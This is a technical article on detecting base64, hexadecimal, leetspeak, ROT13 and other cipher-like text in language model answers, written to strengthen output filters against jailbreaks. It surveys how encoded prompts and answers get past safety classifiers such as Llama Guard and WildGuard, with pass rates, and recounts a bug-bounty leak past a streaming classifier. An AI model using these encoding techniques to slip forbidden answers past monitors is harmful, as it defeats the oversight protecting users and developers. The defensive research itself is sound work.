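# Detecting encoded and cipher-like text in language model outputs

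## What a detector of encoded answers has to do

Developers of large language models usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and run separate programs to check the text that goes in and comes out. One such program, an output filter, reads the model's answer and can stop it before the user sees it. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Some jailbreaks ask for the answer in base64, a cipher, a private code, or a language with little training text. The filter then receives a string with nothing recognisably forbidden in it, which the user turns back into readable text. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this output obfuscation.

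Encoded text is text rewritten by a rule, so that a reader must convert it back to understand it. The term here covers encodings, ciphers and codes. The readable message is the plaintext, and the rewritten message is the ciphertext.

### How a concealed answer gets past a filter

The user asks a question and tells the model to encode its answer. The model encodes the answer as it writes, the filter scores the ciphertext, and the user decodes it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023) described an early version in which both the question and the answer were in base64, an encoding that turns every three bytes of data into four characters from an alphabet of 64. The paper attributed the problem to "mismatched generalization", meaning that a model learns from a wide range of text, including base64, but its safety training covers a much narrower range, so it can follow base64 requests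 that it hasn't been trained to refuse.

The same gap can exist between a model and its filter. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that base64, ciphers and translation into Zulu all easily got unsafe prompts past Llama Guard, Meta's openly released safety classifier, and attributes this to its fine-tuning on unsafe prompts in English. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and a similar classifier, WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in each of 19 disguises. Neither blocked any request in base64 or hexadecimal. When the only disguise was invisible characters between the letters, Llama Guard 3 blocked 83 requests and WildGuard blocked 71.

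Those were prompts rather than answers, and the two classifiers are small. Newer ones can do much better. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested six recent systems as judges of harmful requests. One of them, Jev, let through only 10% of requests in base64 and 9% in leetspeak (digits and symbols standing in for letters), and these were its worst results on four encodings. Filters therefore differ in how well they catch encoded text such as base64, so a builder has to test the one in use.

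Concealment also makes the model less useful to the attacker, because the model has to understand the rule and then write under it. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) found that leetspeak and encoded wrappers cut harmful compliance by five open-weight models almost to zero, while failures to understand the request rose sharply. Stronger models also do worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, under two jailbreaks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. The difference between the two results worries them more than the average loss, since it suggests that attackers can look for disguises that do less damage to the answer. Claude Opus 4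 is also no longer a leading model, and a better one would probably lose less accuracy.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more reassuring result in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They ran ten kinds of jailbreak through whole systems, with filters on both the prompt and the answer, and found that nearly every kind could be detected by at least one filter. Protection therefore depends on which filter a deployer chooses. CodeChameleon, an attack that encrypts the request and supplies the function for decrypting it, passed one widely used moderation service at both stages in 76% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B, although another filter, PromptGuard, flagged all of its prompts. Also, by Xin and colleagues' descriptions, none of the ten attacks is built around an encoded answer.

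### Noticing, decoding and judging

"Catching" an encoded answer may mean noticing that the text is encoded, decoding it, or judging whether its content is harmful. A base64 string that decodes to a bread recipe should trigger an encoding detector but not a harm detector, while a dangerous instruction in plain English should trigger only the harm detector. A program can also notice a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with a fixed other letter or symbol, without having the key or decoding any of the message.

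Yang and colleagues' system converts the prompt to English before Llama Guard classifies it, using a base64 decoder, a program that undoes simple letter shifts, and a language detector coupled to Google's translation service. Llama Guard alone stopped 57.65% of their jailbreak prompts, and adding only the conversion step raised that by 18.58 percentage points. Conversion doesn't help with a code that none of the decoders covers, but simply warning that the text looks encoded still has some value in that case.

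A single classifier can also decode a prompt and still fail to judge it harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained a small linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless plaintext using the safety classifiers' activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. They then applied it unchanged to encoded prompts. With invisible characters between the letters, about 8% of harmful prompts for Llama Guard 3 and 7% for WildGuard left a detectable trace of their content in the activations but still received the verdict "safe". The method was inconclusive for real ciphers. An early result seemed to show that Llama Guard 3 represented 77% of the harmful prompts in a letter-shift cipher while blocking none, but Zhang and colleagues discarded it as an artefact because the underlying language model could not decode that cipher.

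Their other finding matters more to anyone building a detector. Where they could measure reliably, the two classifiers blocked at most 1 in 100 of the prompts whose content the classifiers had not recovered. Strange-looking text alone did not trigger them. A classifier of harmful content therefore cannot be expected to detect encoding as well, and a separate tool is needed for that. Such a tool would not determine what to do with a flagged answer, which may be harmless, like the bread recipe.

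### The families of concealment

What there is to notice depends on the disguise. The table takes the plaintext "meet at noon" through the main families.

| Family | "meet at noon" becomes | Trace in the answer | Legitimate answer that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| New character set (base64, hexadecimal, binary) | bWVldCBhdCBub29u, or 6d656574206174206e6f6f6e | A small fixed alphabet; long runs without normal words | A file hash, an encryption key, an image embedded in a web page |
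| Changed letters (ROT13, keyed substitution) | zrrg ng abba | Word lengths survive, but the common letters are the wrong ones | A worked example in a cipher lesson; a puzzle solution in ROT13 |
| Partly changed letters (leetspeak, inserted characters) | m33t 4t n00n, or m.e.e.t a.t n.o.o.n | Digits, symbols or invisible characters inside words | Program code, part numbers, gamers' nicknames |
| Reordered text | noon ta teem | Normal letter counts, abnormal letter pairs or word order | An anagram; an exercise in reversing strings |
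| Codewords and invented codes | water the tulips | Often none in the characters; the meaning depends on the prompt | Gardening advice; a glossary for a made-up language |
| Message inside ordinary sentences | "Nobody opened our newsletter" (the initials spell "noon") | Slightly forced wording, or a pattern in initials or word lengths | An acrostic poem, or other writing under a constraint |
| Low-resource language | The same sentence in Zulu | A language that does not fit the conversation | An ordinary reply to a Zulu speaker |

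ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, while a keyed substitution replaces letters using a private mapping. An invented code rewrites words or letters by a private rule that the prompt sets out. A low-resource language, such as Zulu, has little text available for training models and filters. Such languages are not ciphers, but the table includes them because of their effect on filters.

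Some rows are harder to detect than others. Base64 leaves a mark that a short program can find, while "water the tulips" leaves none. Attackers can also combine rows, or encode only one paragraph of a long answer. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that leak passwords and similar data in disguise, included several of the harder schemes: chains of synonyms, retellings as a story, and a code that carries the message in word lengths. A detector may therefore score well on a list of encodings because it catches the easy ones.

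The last column matters as much as the third. Program code is full of odd symbols, and people often ask language models for it. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) look for text that breaks into unusually short pieces, but they found that ordinary Chinese and Arabic could resemble encoded text by that measure. The answer in the cipher lesson really does contain encoded text, but for an innocent purpose.

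### True positives, false positives and AUC

Most detectors give each answer a score and flag every answer above a threshold. Suppose a detector scores four encoded answers at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five ordinary ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The encoded answer at 0.3 might be an acrostic, and the ordinary answer at 0.7 might be a list of file hashes.

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four encoded answers, so its true-positive rate, the share of encoded answers that it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the five ordinary answers, the file hashes, so its false-positive rate is 20%. With the threshold at 0.75, the detector no longer flags the file hashes, and the false-positive rate falls to zero. But it also misses the encoded answer that scored 0.6, and the true-positive rate drops to 50%.

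AUC, short for "area under the curve", describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random encoded answer above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Four encoded and five ordinary answers make 20 pairs. The encoded answers at 0.9 and 0.8 each beat all five ordinary ones, the one at 0.6 beats four, and the one at 0.3 beats three:

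AUC = (5 + 5 + 4 + 3) / 20 = 0.85

A true-positive rate means little without a false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues found that WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts when stacked accent marks disguised the letters, but it also blocked 45 of 100 harmless prompts in plain English, so the 25 blocks don't show partial success. That test measured how well WildGuard judges harm, but a detector of encoding needs the same comparison.

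AUC can also be misleading, because it depends on which ordinary answers the tester collected. Revankar and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, and it reached an AUC of 1.000 on types of encoding it had not met in training. The same detector then flagged every task in a set of harmless tasks about encoding, such as explaining what base64 is. The ordinary answers used to calculate the AUC included nothing similar, so a buyer who saw only that score would not have known about these false positives.

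### What the detector can read

Some detectors receive only the answer. This arrangement needs the fewest resources, and it works on stored text or on a model that somebody else runs. It is enough for many of the disguises in the table because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, base64 and many others can be understood without the prompt. But *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) presents a proof that this approach is limited in principle.

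A selective policy divides all strings up to some length into permitted and forbidden ones, with at least one of each. Pairing some of the permitted strings with an equal number of forbidden ones gives a reversible rule, *g*, which turns each forbidden string *y* into a permitted string *g*(*y*). If the model can follow any such rule and the user knows how to undo it, a filter cannot determine whether one of these permitted strings is literal or was produced from *y*. Glukhov and colleagues also assume that a disguised forbidden text stays forbidden whenever its recipient can recover it. The permitted string would then also have to be forbidden, which is a contradiction. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or to permit nothing.

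If "water the tulips" stands for "meet at noon", nothing in those three words reveals it, so a detector of encoding fails on them for the same reason as a judge of harm. Glukhov and colleagues' proof is weaker in practice than it sounds because it lets the user pair any phrase with any meaning. They acknowledge that real attackers mostly rely on general-purpose transformations, which don't require knowing which strings the filter permits, and many of these leave detectable traces in the text. A filter that sees only answers can therefore still be useful, although the proof shows that it can't be perfect.

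Other detectors take both the prompt and the answer as input. An invented code usually has to appear in the prompt for the model to follow it, so the prompt can show that a remark about tulips or "food flavorings" may have a coded meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer alone. The prompt classifier's training included blocking attempts to arrange coded communication. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced both with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of its prompt.

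A detector has the most access when it works inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text, and it may detect the content or the process of encoding it even when the text reveals neither. *NeuroFilter* (2026) tested probes on a model that shifted every letter of its output three places in the alphabet so that a filter based on meaning could not read it. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, because customers who use the model through a company's interface don't receive its activations.

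A detector may have to decide before the answer is complete, because chat services show text as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues' answer classifier updates its score at every token (often a word or part of one) and halts the output once the score crosses the threshold, but any text already on the user's screen stays there. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break an early version of the classifier in a bug-bounty programme. During the programme, a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, enough for a few lines of ciphertext.

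## Recognising base64, hexadecimal and leetspeak by their characters

Base64 and hexadecimal follow public rules and need no key, so a detector that sees only the answer can decode a suspicious string and check whether the result is readable. Leetspeak is harder to decode this way because people make up their own substitutions.

### Converting base64 back

Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, sets out the standard form. Its alphabet consists of the 26 capital letters, the 26 small letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". An encoder takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time, cuts them into four pieces of six bits and looks up a character for each piece. If the message ends partway through a group, the encoder fills the group up to four characters with one or two equals signs, called padding. A detector reverses the process:

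1. Find long runs of characters from the base64 alphabet, say 16 or more in a row.
2. Check that the length is a multiple of four and that any equals signs come at the end. Some programs leave the padding off, so a careful detector also accepts a remainder of two or three. A remainder of one cannot occur.
3. Convert each group of four characters back into three bytes.
4. Test whether the bytes are printable text. In ASCII, the standard numbering of English letters, digits and punctuation, the printable characters are the 95 values from 32 to 126.

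In base64, the 24-character sentence "the train leaves at noon" becomes the 32-character string dGhlIHRyYWluIGxlYXZlcyBhdCBub29u. Every character is in the base64 alphabet, and the length is a multiple of four. The first group of four, dGhl, stands for the values 29, 6, 33 and 37, whose bits regroup into the bytes 116, 104 and 101, or "the". The other seven groups also decode to printable text. This is grounds for flagging the answer, and the detector can pass the plaintext to the output filter.

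Passing the alphabet and length checks proves little unless the text is also decoded. The word "responsibilities" has 16 letters and passes both checks, but its first decoded byte is 173, which is outside ASCII. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a prompt filter, searches for base64 in windows of only four characters. Taken literally, that rule matches "noon" and every longer English word, and according to the paper, legitimate prompts may contain similar patterns. The jailbreak detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) has a stricter rule. It requires a minimum length, a minimum share of characters from the alphabet and successful decoding. If "successful" only means that the decoder returned no error, "responsibilities" would still pass.

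How often would something other than encoded text pass the printable-text test by accident? Suppose that the bytes are random, with all 256 values equally likely and each byte independent of the others. The chance that *n* bytes are all printable is then

(95/256)ⁿ

A run of eight base64 characters decodes to six bytes, and the chance that six random bytes are all printable ASCII is about 2,600 in a million. For a run of 16 characters, which decodes to 12 bytes, the chance is about 7 in a million. A service that checks millions of answers would therefore get many false alarms if it set the minimum length at eight. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret*, a rule in a commercial scanner for leaked passwords and keys, sets the minimum at 28 characters.

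The assumption of randomness fits encryption keys and hashes, but it doesn't fit words. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero bit, so in base64 that decodes to ASCII, the first character in each group of four must be a capital letter or one of the letters a to f. A lowercase word of 16 letters can decode to ASCII only if its 1st, 5th, 9th and 13th letters are all between a and f. That is rare, but some short words do decode to ASCII, such as "bill", which becomes "n)e". File paths and the run-together names in program code follow other patterns, so a builder should measure their false-positive rate on real code instead of relying on the formula.

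A detector need not require every byte to be printable, since a model may make a mistake while encoding. Allowing two unprintable bytes in 24 raises the chance that random bytes pass the test from about 5 in 100 billion to only about 4 in 100 million. Russian or Chinese plaintext needs a different test because its bytes are mostly above 127. For such text, the detector can check for valid UTF-8, the usual way of storing text in any script.

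Some harmless strings will be flagged because they really are encoded text. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a filter for AI agents, includes SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ= ("Hello World") among its benign examples and pairs it with a base64 string that carries a malicious instruction. Only the decoded text distinguishes the two, which is another reason to keep it. An image embedded in a web page decodes to unprintable bytes, so it is not flagged.

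### Telling hexadecimal text from a hash

Hexadecimal writes each byte as two characters from 0–9 and a–f. The same procedure works, with an even length in place of a multiple of four. The train sentence becomes

74686520747261696e206c6561766573206174206e6f6f6e

In hexadecimal, every printable ASCII byte starts with a digit from 2 to 7, and all 24 pairs in the example start with 2, 6 or 7. A SHA-256 hash, which software sites publish so that users can check a download, uses the same 16 characters and looks much the same to a person. But if the hash's 32 bytes are random, the chance that all of them are printable is about 2 in 100 trillion. A detector can therefore flag the encoded sentence and ignore the hash.

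The test is weaker on ordinary numbers, because a string of decimal digits is also valid hexadecimal. A pair of digits converts to a printable character if the first digit is 2 to 7, which happens 60% of the time if the digits are random. A 16-digit account number then passes with probability 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, compared with less than 0.04% for eight random bytes. Web colour codes pass even more often (the grey 666666, for example, converts to "fff"), but a minimum length excludes them. For long numbers, a detector can also require some recognisable words in the decoded text.

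### Character entropy

Instead of decoding, many tools calculate how evenly a string uses its characters. If *pᵢ* is the share of the string taken up by character *i*, the character entropy is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

measured in bits per character. A string of one repeated letter scores 0. The maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the alphabet's size, as Rossow, in *pg_randomness v1.1 released*, points out, which gives 6 bits for base64 and 5 for base32, a related encoding with 32 characters. For hexadecimal it is 4.

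A short string cannot get near those limits. A 20-character string contains at most 20 different characters, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. *detect-secrets*, an open-source tool that searches program code for passwords and keys, uses a default threshold of 4.5 bits for base64, which no string shorter than 23 characters can reach. CredSweeper, another scanner, raises its threshold with length, from 3.9 bits at 20 characters to 4.4 at 32 and 5.0 at 60 or more.

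A length-dependent limit fixes the arithmetic, but there is a more basic difficulty for anyone looking for encoded sentences:

| String | Characters | Entropy, bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| "the train leaves at noon" | 24 | 3.38 |
| The same sentence in base64 | 32 | 4.16 |
| Random base64 characters | 32 | about 4.6 on average |
| The same sentence in hexadecimal | 48 | 3.19 |
| Random hexadecimal digits, such as a hash | 64 | about 3.8 on average |

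In both alphabets, the random string has higher entropy than the hidden sentence. The base64 sentence falls below the entropy limits of 4.5 in *detect-secrets* and 4.4 in CredSweeper. Josefsson explains that base encoding adds no entropy to the plaintext and leaves a characteristic distribution of characters. In the example, the letter "l" appears four times because English text is repetitive. An entropy limit high enough to exclude ordinary text will therefore tend to catch keys and hashes but miss the short encoded messages that an output filter mainly needs to find.

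### What secret scanners learned about entropy

Secret scanners search code for passwords and access keys that programmers have published by accident. Developers of these scanners have worked for years with rules for detecting random-looking strings, with mostly discouraging results.

Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran nine scanners on 818 code repositories. For five of them, fewer than 7% of the alerts were correct. SpectralOps raised 1,547,994 alerts, of which 4,777 were real secrets. They blame overly general patterns and "ineffective entropy calculation". One of their examples, the string "ThisIsAReallyLongString", scores about 4.1 bits, almost the same as the random-looking string of letters and digits they compare it with. So lowering the limit to 4.0 to catch the train sentence in base64 would also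 catch ordinary names in program code. Scanners also reported many commit IDs, the hexadecimal labels that the version-control program Git gives to saved changes. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a comparison on web applications, one scanner produced 1,402 false positives. False positives in that study included file hashes, build fingerprints and constants from programming frameworks. An output filter would encounter all of these in answers that contain code.

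Entropy rules also miss real secrets. Yelp (2018), the developer of *detect-secrets*, warned that entropy checks overlook bad passwords because they only work on secrets that are somewhat random. *AssetHarvester* (2024) found that scanners rejected genuine secrets because of their entropy scores, and improved its results partly by ignoring entropy and tracing which values the code passes to a database.

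Most of the remedies add information that entropy doesn't capture. GitGuardian's *Generic high entropy secret* requires only 3 bits of entropy, but the string must also contain two digits, and the code must assign it to a variable with a name such as "token" or "api_key". The rule then applies a dictionary filter and long exclusion lists for hashes, file paths, version numbers and other familiar strings. A simple word filter can remove many of the false matches. *Rare Not Random*, by the maintainer of the scanner Betterleaks, reports that an entropy limit of 3.5, applied to strings that a pattern search had already picked out, kept 70.4% of the real secrets, but only 21.1% of the strings it kept were real. Discarding strings that contained more than one word of four or more letters raised the share of kept strings that were real to 76.6%, while the share of real secrets kept fell by only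 about three percentage points.

Other developers check what a string is for. In *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets*, Leon recalls that entropy checks and a few patterns produced far more false alarms than real finds, and that his company's customers wanted reports only of keys that still worked. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes using a language model to check how the code uses a value, for example whether it ends up in a login request. This check removed 75.76% of the alerts that customers had already confirmed as false.

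An output filter can check a suspected encoded string by decoding it and testing whether the result is printable text. This does a similar job to trying out a suspected key, which isn't possible with a hidden message. CredSweeper already decodes base64 candidates, but it drops those that decode to ASCII text because it is built to find random keys. An output filter would keep those strings and drop the rest.

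Data loss prevention tools, which companies use to stop confidential data from leaving their networks, offer limited help with encoded text. Cisco's *Sensitive Data Detection Basics* states that its system does not detect sensitive data in base64, and Broadcom's *Is Symantec Data Loss Prevention (DLP) able to inspect Base64 encoded files?* states that versions 15 and 16 cannot inspect base64 or ROT13. Broadcom's reason is the processing required to decode every file. This is a fair objection for a company's entire file traffic but a weak one for a chat answer of a few thousand characters, which can be decoded in a tiny fraction of the time the model needs to write it. Microsoft does have a rule for two common sizes of base64 key, 44 and 88 characters, but it relies heavily on nearby names such as "AccountKey", and Microsoft gives its only example of a match a low confidence rating.

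### Leetspeak

Leetspeak has no standard decoder, so Zychlinski and Kainan, who tested detection by characters per token, had to choose their own table of substitutions. They replaced a with 4, b with 8, e with 3, g with 6, o with 0, s with 5 and t with 7, and both i and l with 1. The train sentence then becomes "7h3 7r41n 134v35 47 n00n".

The quickest check is to count the words that mix letters and digits. Here it finds four out of five, missing only "47", which has no letters. The check needs no table, so it still works when the choice of digits is unusual. But it also flags MP3, H2O, PS5, int32 and C6H12O6, the formula for glucose. *SingGuard-NSFA* includes a question about order A7B3D among its harmless examples for the same reason. A chemistry lesson or a page of code could easily have a higher share of such words than lightly disguised English, so the check is only useful for selecting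 answers to examine more closely. It can also miss words disguised with symbols. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found a user of the gaming platform writing "n@me", which contains no digit.

A substitution table can also turn the text back into letters. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for finding abuse in game chat, does this to all text before it looks up any words. Its table maps 1 to i, so the example would become "the train ieaves at noon". A detector that tries both i and l recovers "leaves", but it has to consider two candidates for each 1 in a word.

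Reversal alone doesn't identify leetspeak, because the table also turns digits into letters in ordinary strings. A better test is to count the strings that weren't dictionary words before reversal but are afterwards. The example scores five out of five once the detector tries both readings of 1. Most of the strings that the ratio wrongly flagged don't become words. For example, MP3 becomes "MPe", int32 becomes "inte2", and the formula for glucose becomes "CgHi2Og".

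Short strings still cause false matches. In a chess commentary, the squares a5, a7, b3 and h1 become "as", "at", "be" and "hi". The HTML headings h1 and h3 become "hi" and "he", and the plain numbers 17 and 50 become "it" and "so". Counting only words of four letters or more removes all of these but keeps "train", "leaves" and "noon" in the example. Requiring several different matches also helps avoid flagging gamers' nicknames such as "Sh4dow", which are real leetspeak but usually innocent.

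The dictionary check is the best of these methods for common leetspeak, but its results depend on the substitution table. The film title *Se7en* uses 7 for v, and both of the tables above would turn it into "Seten". *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) sorts leetspeak into five levels of visual complexity, with several substitutes for some letters. The Roblox study describes a range from "n00b" to dense strings of symbols that are hard to detect. Trying every substitute for every letter would recover more disguised words but would also turn more part numbers into English by accident. However, the 2022 paper notes that people on social networks usually use one substitute per letter. If a model does the same throughout an answer, the result is a substitution cipher with unusual symbols, and letter frequencies can help even when no table fits.

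### Why familiar encodings still get missed

Detectors miss some encoded text because it uses a variant alphabet. Josefsson also defines a form of base64 for web addresses, with "-" and "_" in place of "+" and "/", and two versions of base32. A detector with a single decoder will break a run at the first unfamiliar character or decode it wrongly. CredSweeper switches alphabets when it finds a hyphen or an underscore, and trying each published variant takes little computation. A private ordering of the 64 characters is harder to handle, because the string still passes the alphabet and length checks but decodes to nonsense, so the detector cannot distinguish it from an encryption key.

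Separators can also make a detector miss encoded text. Email software breaks base64 into lines of at most 76 characters, and an older standard used 64, so even innocent base64 is often split across lines. Josefsson requires decoders to reject characters outside the alphabet unless a particular format permits them, while the email standard has decoders skip them. If the detector's decoder is strict and the user's is lenient, the user can read a message that the detector rejected as invalid. Cisco reports a simple case of the same weakness in its own system, which recognises a phone number but misses it when spaces separate the digits.

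A detector can fix this by deleting spaces, line breaks and punctuation and trying again, but this also turns ordinary prose into new candidates. Without its spaces, the train sentence becomes "thetrainleavesatnoon", a run of 20 letters that passes the alphabet and length checks. The printable-text test rejects it because the first decoded byte is 182, but a detector depends more on that test the more it cleans up its input.

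Decoded text can be printable without being readable. If someone encodes the train sentence in base64 twice, decoding it once gives another line of base64, which is printable but which an output filter cannot interpret. The detector has to repeat the whole procedure on its own result, with a cap on the number of rounds to limit the processing a hostile input can cause. The detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* performs a single round and handles only base64. Nested encoding also makes it risky to exempt strings of familiar lengths. The base64 version of the sentence has 32 characters, so encoding that version in hexadecimal gives 64 digits, the same length as a SHA-256 hash. A detector that skipped every 64-digit string to avoid false alarms would miss the encoded sentence.

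Repeated decoding only works if the detector is set up to try the right decoder for each layer. If the inner layer is ROT13, decoding the base64 gives "gur genva yrnirf ng abba". This text is printable and has normal spacing, but none of its five words would count as evidence of English in a dictionary check.

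## Recognising ROT13 and other substitution ciphers by letter frequencies

Text encoded with a substitution cipher such as ROT13 consists of ordinary letters, usually with the spaces kept, so the character checks that detect base64 miss it. The cipher changes which letters are common, but not how unevenly the text uses them. If "t" is the most common letter in the plaintext and becomes "g", then "g" is the most common letter in the ciphertext. A detector can therefore recognise the cipher by combining two statistics, one that measures how unevenly the text uses its letters and one that depends on which letters are common.

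### The index of coincidence and chi-squared

The index of coincidence is the chance that two letters drawn at random from a text are the same. William Friedman, an American codebreaker, introduced it in 1922. If letter *i* occurs *nᵢ* times in a text of *N* letters, then

IC = Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

The index of coincidence is about 0.038 (1/26) for random letters and about 0.067 for English, where a few letters such as "e" and "t" make up much of the text. Some tools multiply the index by 26, which gives 1 for random letters and about 1.73 for English. A simple substitution renames the letters without changing their counts, so the index stays the same.

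The chi-squared distance measures how far the letter counts are from those expected in English:

χ² = Σ (*Oᵢ* − *Eᵢ*)² / *Eᵢ*

Here *Oᵢ* is the number of times letter *i* occurs, and *Eᵢ* is the number expected from English letter frequencies in a text of that length. English text is about 12.7% "e", 9.1% "t" and 2.0% "g", so the expected counts in a text of 38 letters are 4.8, 3.4 and 0.8. If letters follow English frequencies, chi-squared averages 25 (one less than the size of the alphabet) at any length, but for a substitution cipher it grows with the length.

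The sentence "the train leaves the station at seven tonight" becomes "gur genva yrnirf gur fgngvba ng frira gbavtug" in ROT13. The plaintext has 38 letters, including eight t's, six e's, and four each of "a" and "n". Both versions have an index of coincidence of 132 / (38 × 37), or 0.094. But chi-squared is about 25 for the plaintext and 127 for the ciphertext. More than half of the 127 comes from the eight g's, where English would have fewer than one. An English-like index with a large chi-squared is the typical sign of a simple substitution.

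The index of 0.094 is a long way from 0.067, although the sentence is perfectly ordinary. Short texts are noisy. If each letter were an independent draw, the index would vary by about this much from one text to another:

| Letters in the text | Standard deviation, English or a substitution of it | Standard deviation, random letters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| 38 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
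| 200 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The averages for English and random letters are less than 0.03 apart, so the values for individual texts overlap heavily when the texts are 20 letters long, but hardly overlap at 200 letters.

Chi-squared is even less steady, because it divides by the expected count, which is tiny for rare letters. In a 38-letter English sentence containing "pizza", the two z's add 138 to the score, more than the ROT13 ciphertext scored in total. Statisticians usually want an expected count of about five in every category, and in 38 letters not even "e" reaches that. Counting j, q, x and z as a single category cuts the z's contribution from 138 to 18, so a builder should at least combine these letters when scoring short answers.

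### Trying all 25 shifts

ROT13 is one of only 25 ciphers that move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so a detector can undo each shift, calculate chi-squared for each result and keep the one with the lowest value. In the example, undoing a shift of 13 gives a chi-squared of 25, and the next-best shift gives about 100. All the candidates have the same length and the same set of counts, so their chi-squared values are directly comparable and the detector relies less on a fixed threshold.

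A detector should still check the best-scoring shift against a dictionary. All eight words of the correct candidate are English, while the second-best candidate begins "nby nluch". The check matters most for short strings and texts with unusual letter frequencies, where a wrong shift can score best. It isn't worth running on single words, since some are words both before and after a shift, as when ROT13 turns "green" into "terra".

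The test also recovers the plaintext, which can go straight to the output filter. If the model uses a private substitution alphabet, none of the 25 shifts will produce English, but the index of coincidence and chi-squared value remain high, so the detector can still flag the answer.

### Reordered text and ciphers with several alphabets

Writing a sentence backwards leaves both statistics unchanged, because the letters are the same. What changes is which letters stand next to each other. "Th", "he", "in" and "on" are among the commonest pairs in English, while "ht" and "eh" are rare. A simple letter-pair score counts how many of the pairs inside words are on a list of the 20 commonest. The example has 30 such pairs:

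| Version of the sentence | Index of coincidence | Chi-squared | Common pairs, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 0.094 | 25 | 14 |
| ROT13 | 0.094 | 127 | 1 |
| Written backwards | 0.094 | 25 | 4 |
| Vigenère cipher, key "lemon" | 0.044 | 614 | 1 |

*A Massive Machine-Learning Approach For Classical Cipher Type Detection Using Feature Engineering* (Leierzopf, Kopal and colleagues, 2021) uses a finer version, which looks up every pair in a table of English pair frequencies and averages the values. It also defines a score for which each pair is reversed before it is looked up. Reversing the pairs in the backwards sentence raises the count from 4 back to 14, which shows that the text is reversed and not merely scrambled. Letter-pair scores help little if only the word order has changed, since the pairs inside each word are still normal.

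The last row of the table shows the Vigenère cipher, which uses several alphabets. It shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword, so the same plaintext letter can turn into different ciphertext letters. In the example, the eight t's become five different letters. This flattens the frequencies, and the index falls to 0.044, close to the value for random letters. A low index with a high chi-squared therefore suggests this kind of cipher, because ordinary prose rarely produces that combination at any length.

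A repeating key also creates a pattern that repeats at the key's length. "Lemon" has five letters, so the 1st, 6th, 11th and every fifth letter after that are shifted by the same amount. If the detector splits the ciphertext into five such groups and averages their indices, the result is 0.11. Splitting it into two, three, four or six groups gives about 0.04 or less. Each of the five groups has only seven or eight letters, so the clear result here is partly luck, and a real detector would need a longer text before relying on this method.

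Other designs flatten the frequencies by using more symbols. *A Matrix-Based Polyalphabetic Algorithm for Information Encoding and Decoding Using Number Sequences* (2026) presents a cipher whose 576-symbol example uses 158 different symbols. The paper reports a chi-squared of about 969, but measures it against a uniform distribution, so a low value would mean flat frequencies, not a resemblance to English. Symbols drawn uniformly at random would average 157, so even this cipher is far from flat. Anyone reusing a published chi-squared threshold needs to check which distribution it was measured against.

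### Unicity distance

How long must a ciphertext be before it has only one possible reading? "Meet at noon" and "keen on ABBA" have the same pattern of repeated letters, so one ten-letter ciphertext could stand for either, depending on the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called the length at which such ambiguity disappears the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the amount of information in the key. A substitution alphabet can be any of 26! orderings of the letters, so its key holds log₂(26!), or 88.4 bits. D is the redundancy of the language per letter. A letter could carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, but in English it carries about 1.5, which leaves 3.2 bits of redundancy. Dividing 88.4 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters. For a simple shift, the key holds 4.7 bits and the same formula gives less than two letters, although "green" and "terra" show that this is only an average.

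The figure of 28 depends on how much of the key must be recovered and on the assumed redundancy. *Information Theory* (2005), a set of lecture notes on cryptography, bases its estimate on a 30-letter message, which contains only about 14 different letters. A codebreaker needn't recover the rest of the key, so the key shrinks to 59.5 bits. The notes also use a lower redundancy, 2.7 bits per letter, and arrive at about 22 letters. The full key with that redundancy would give 33.

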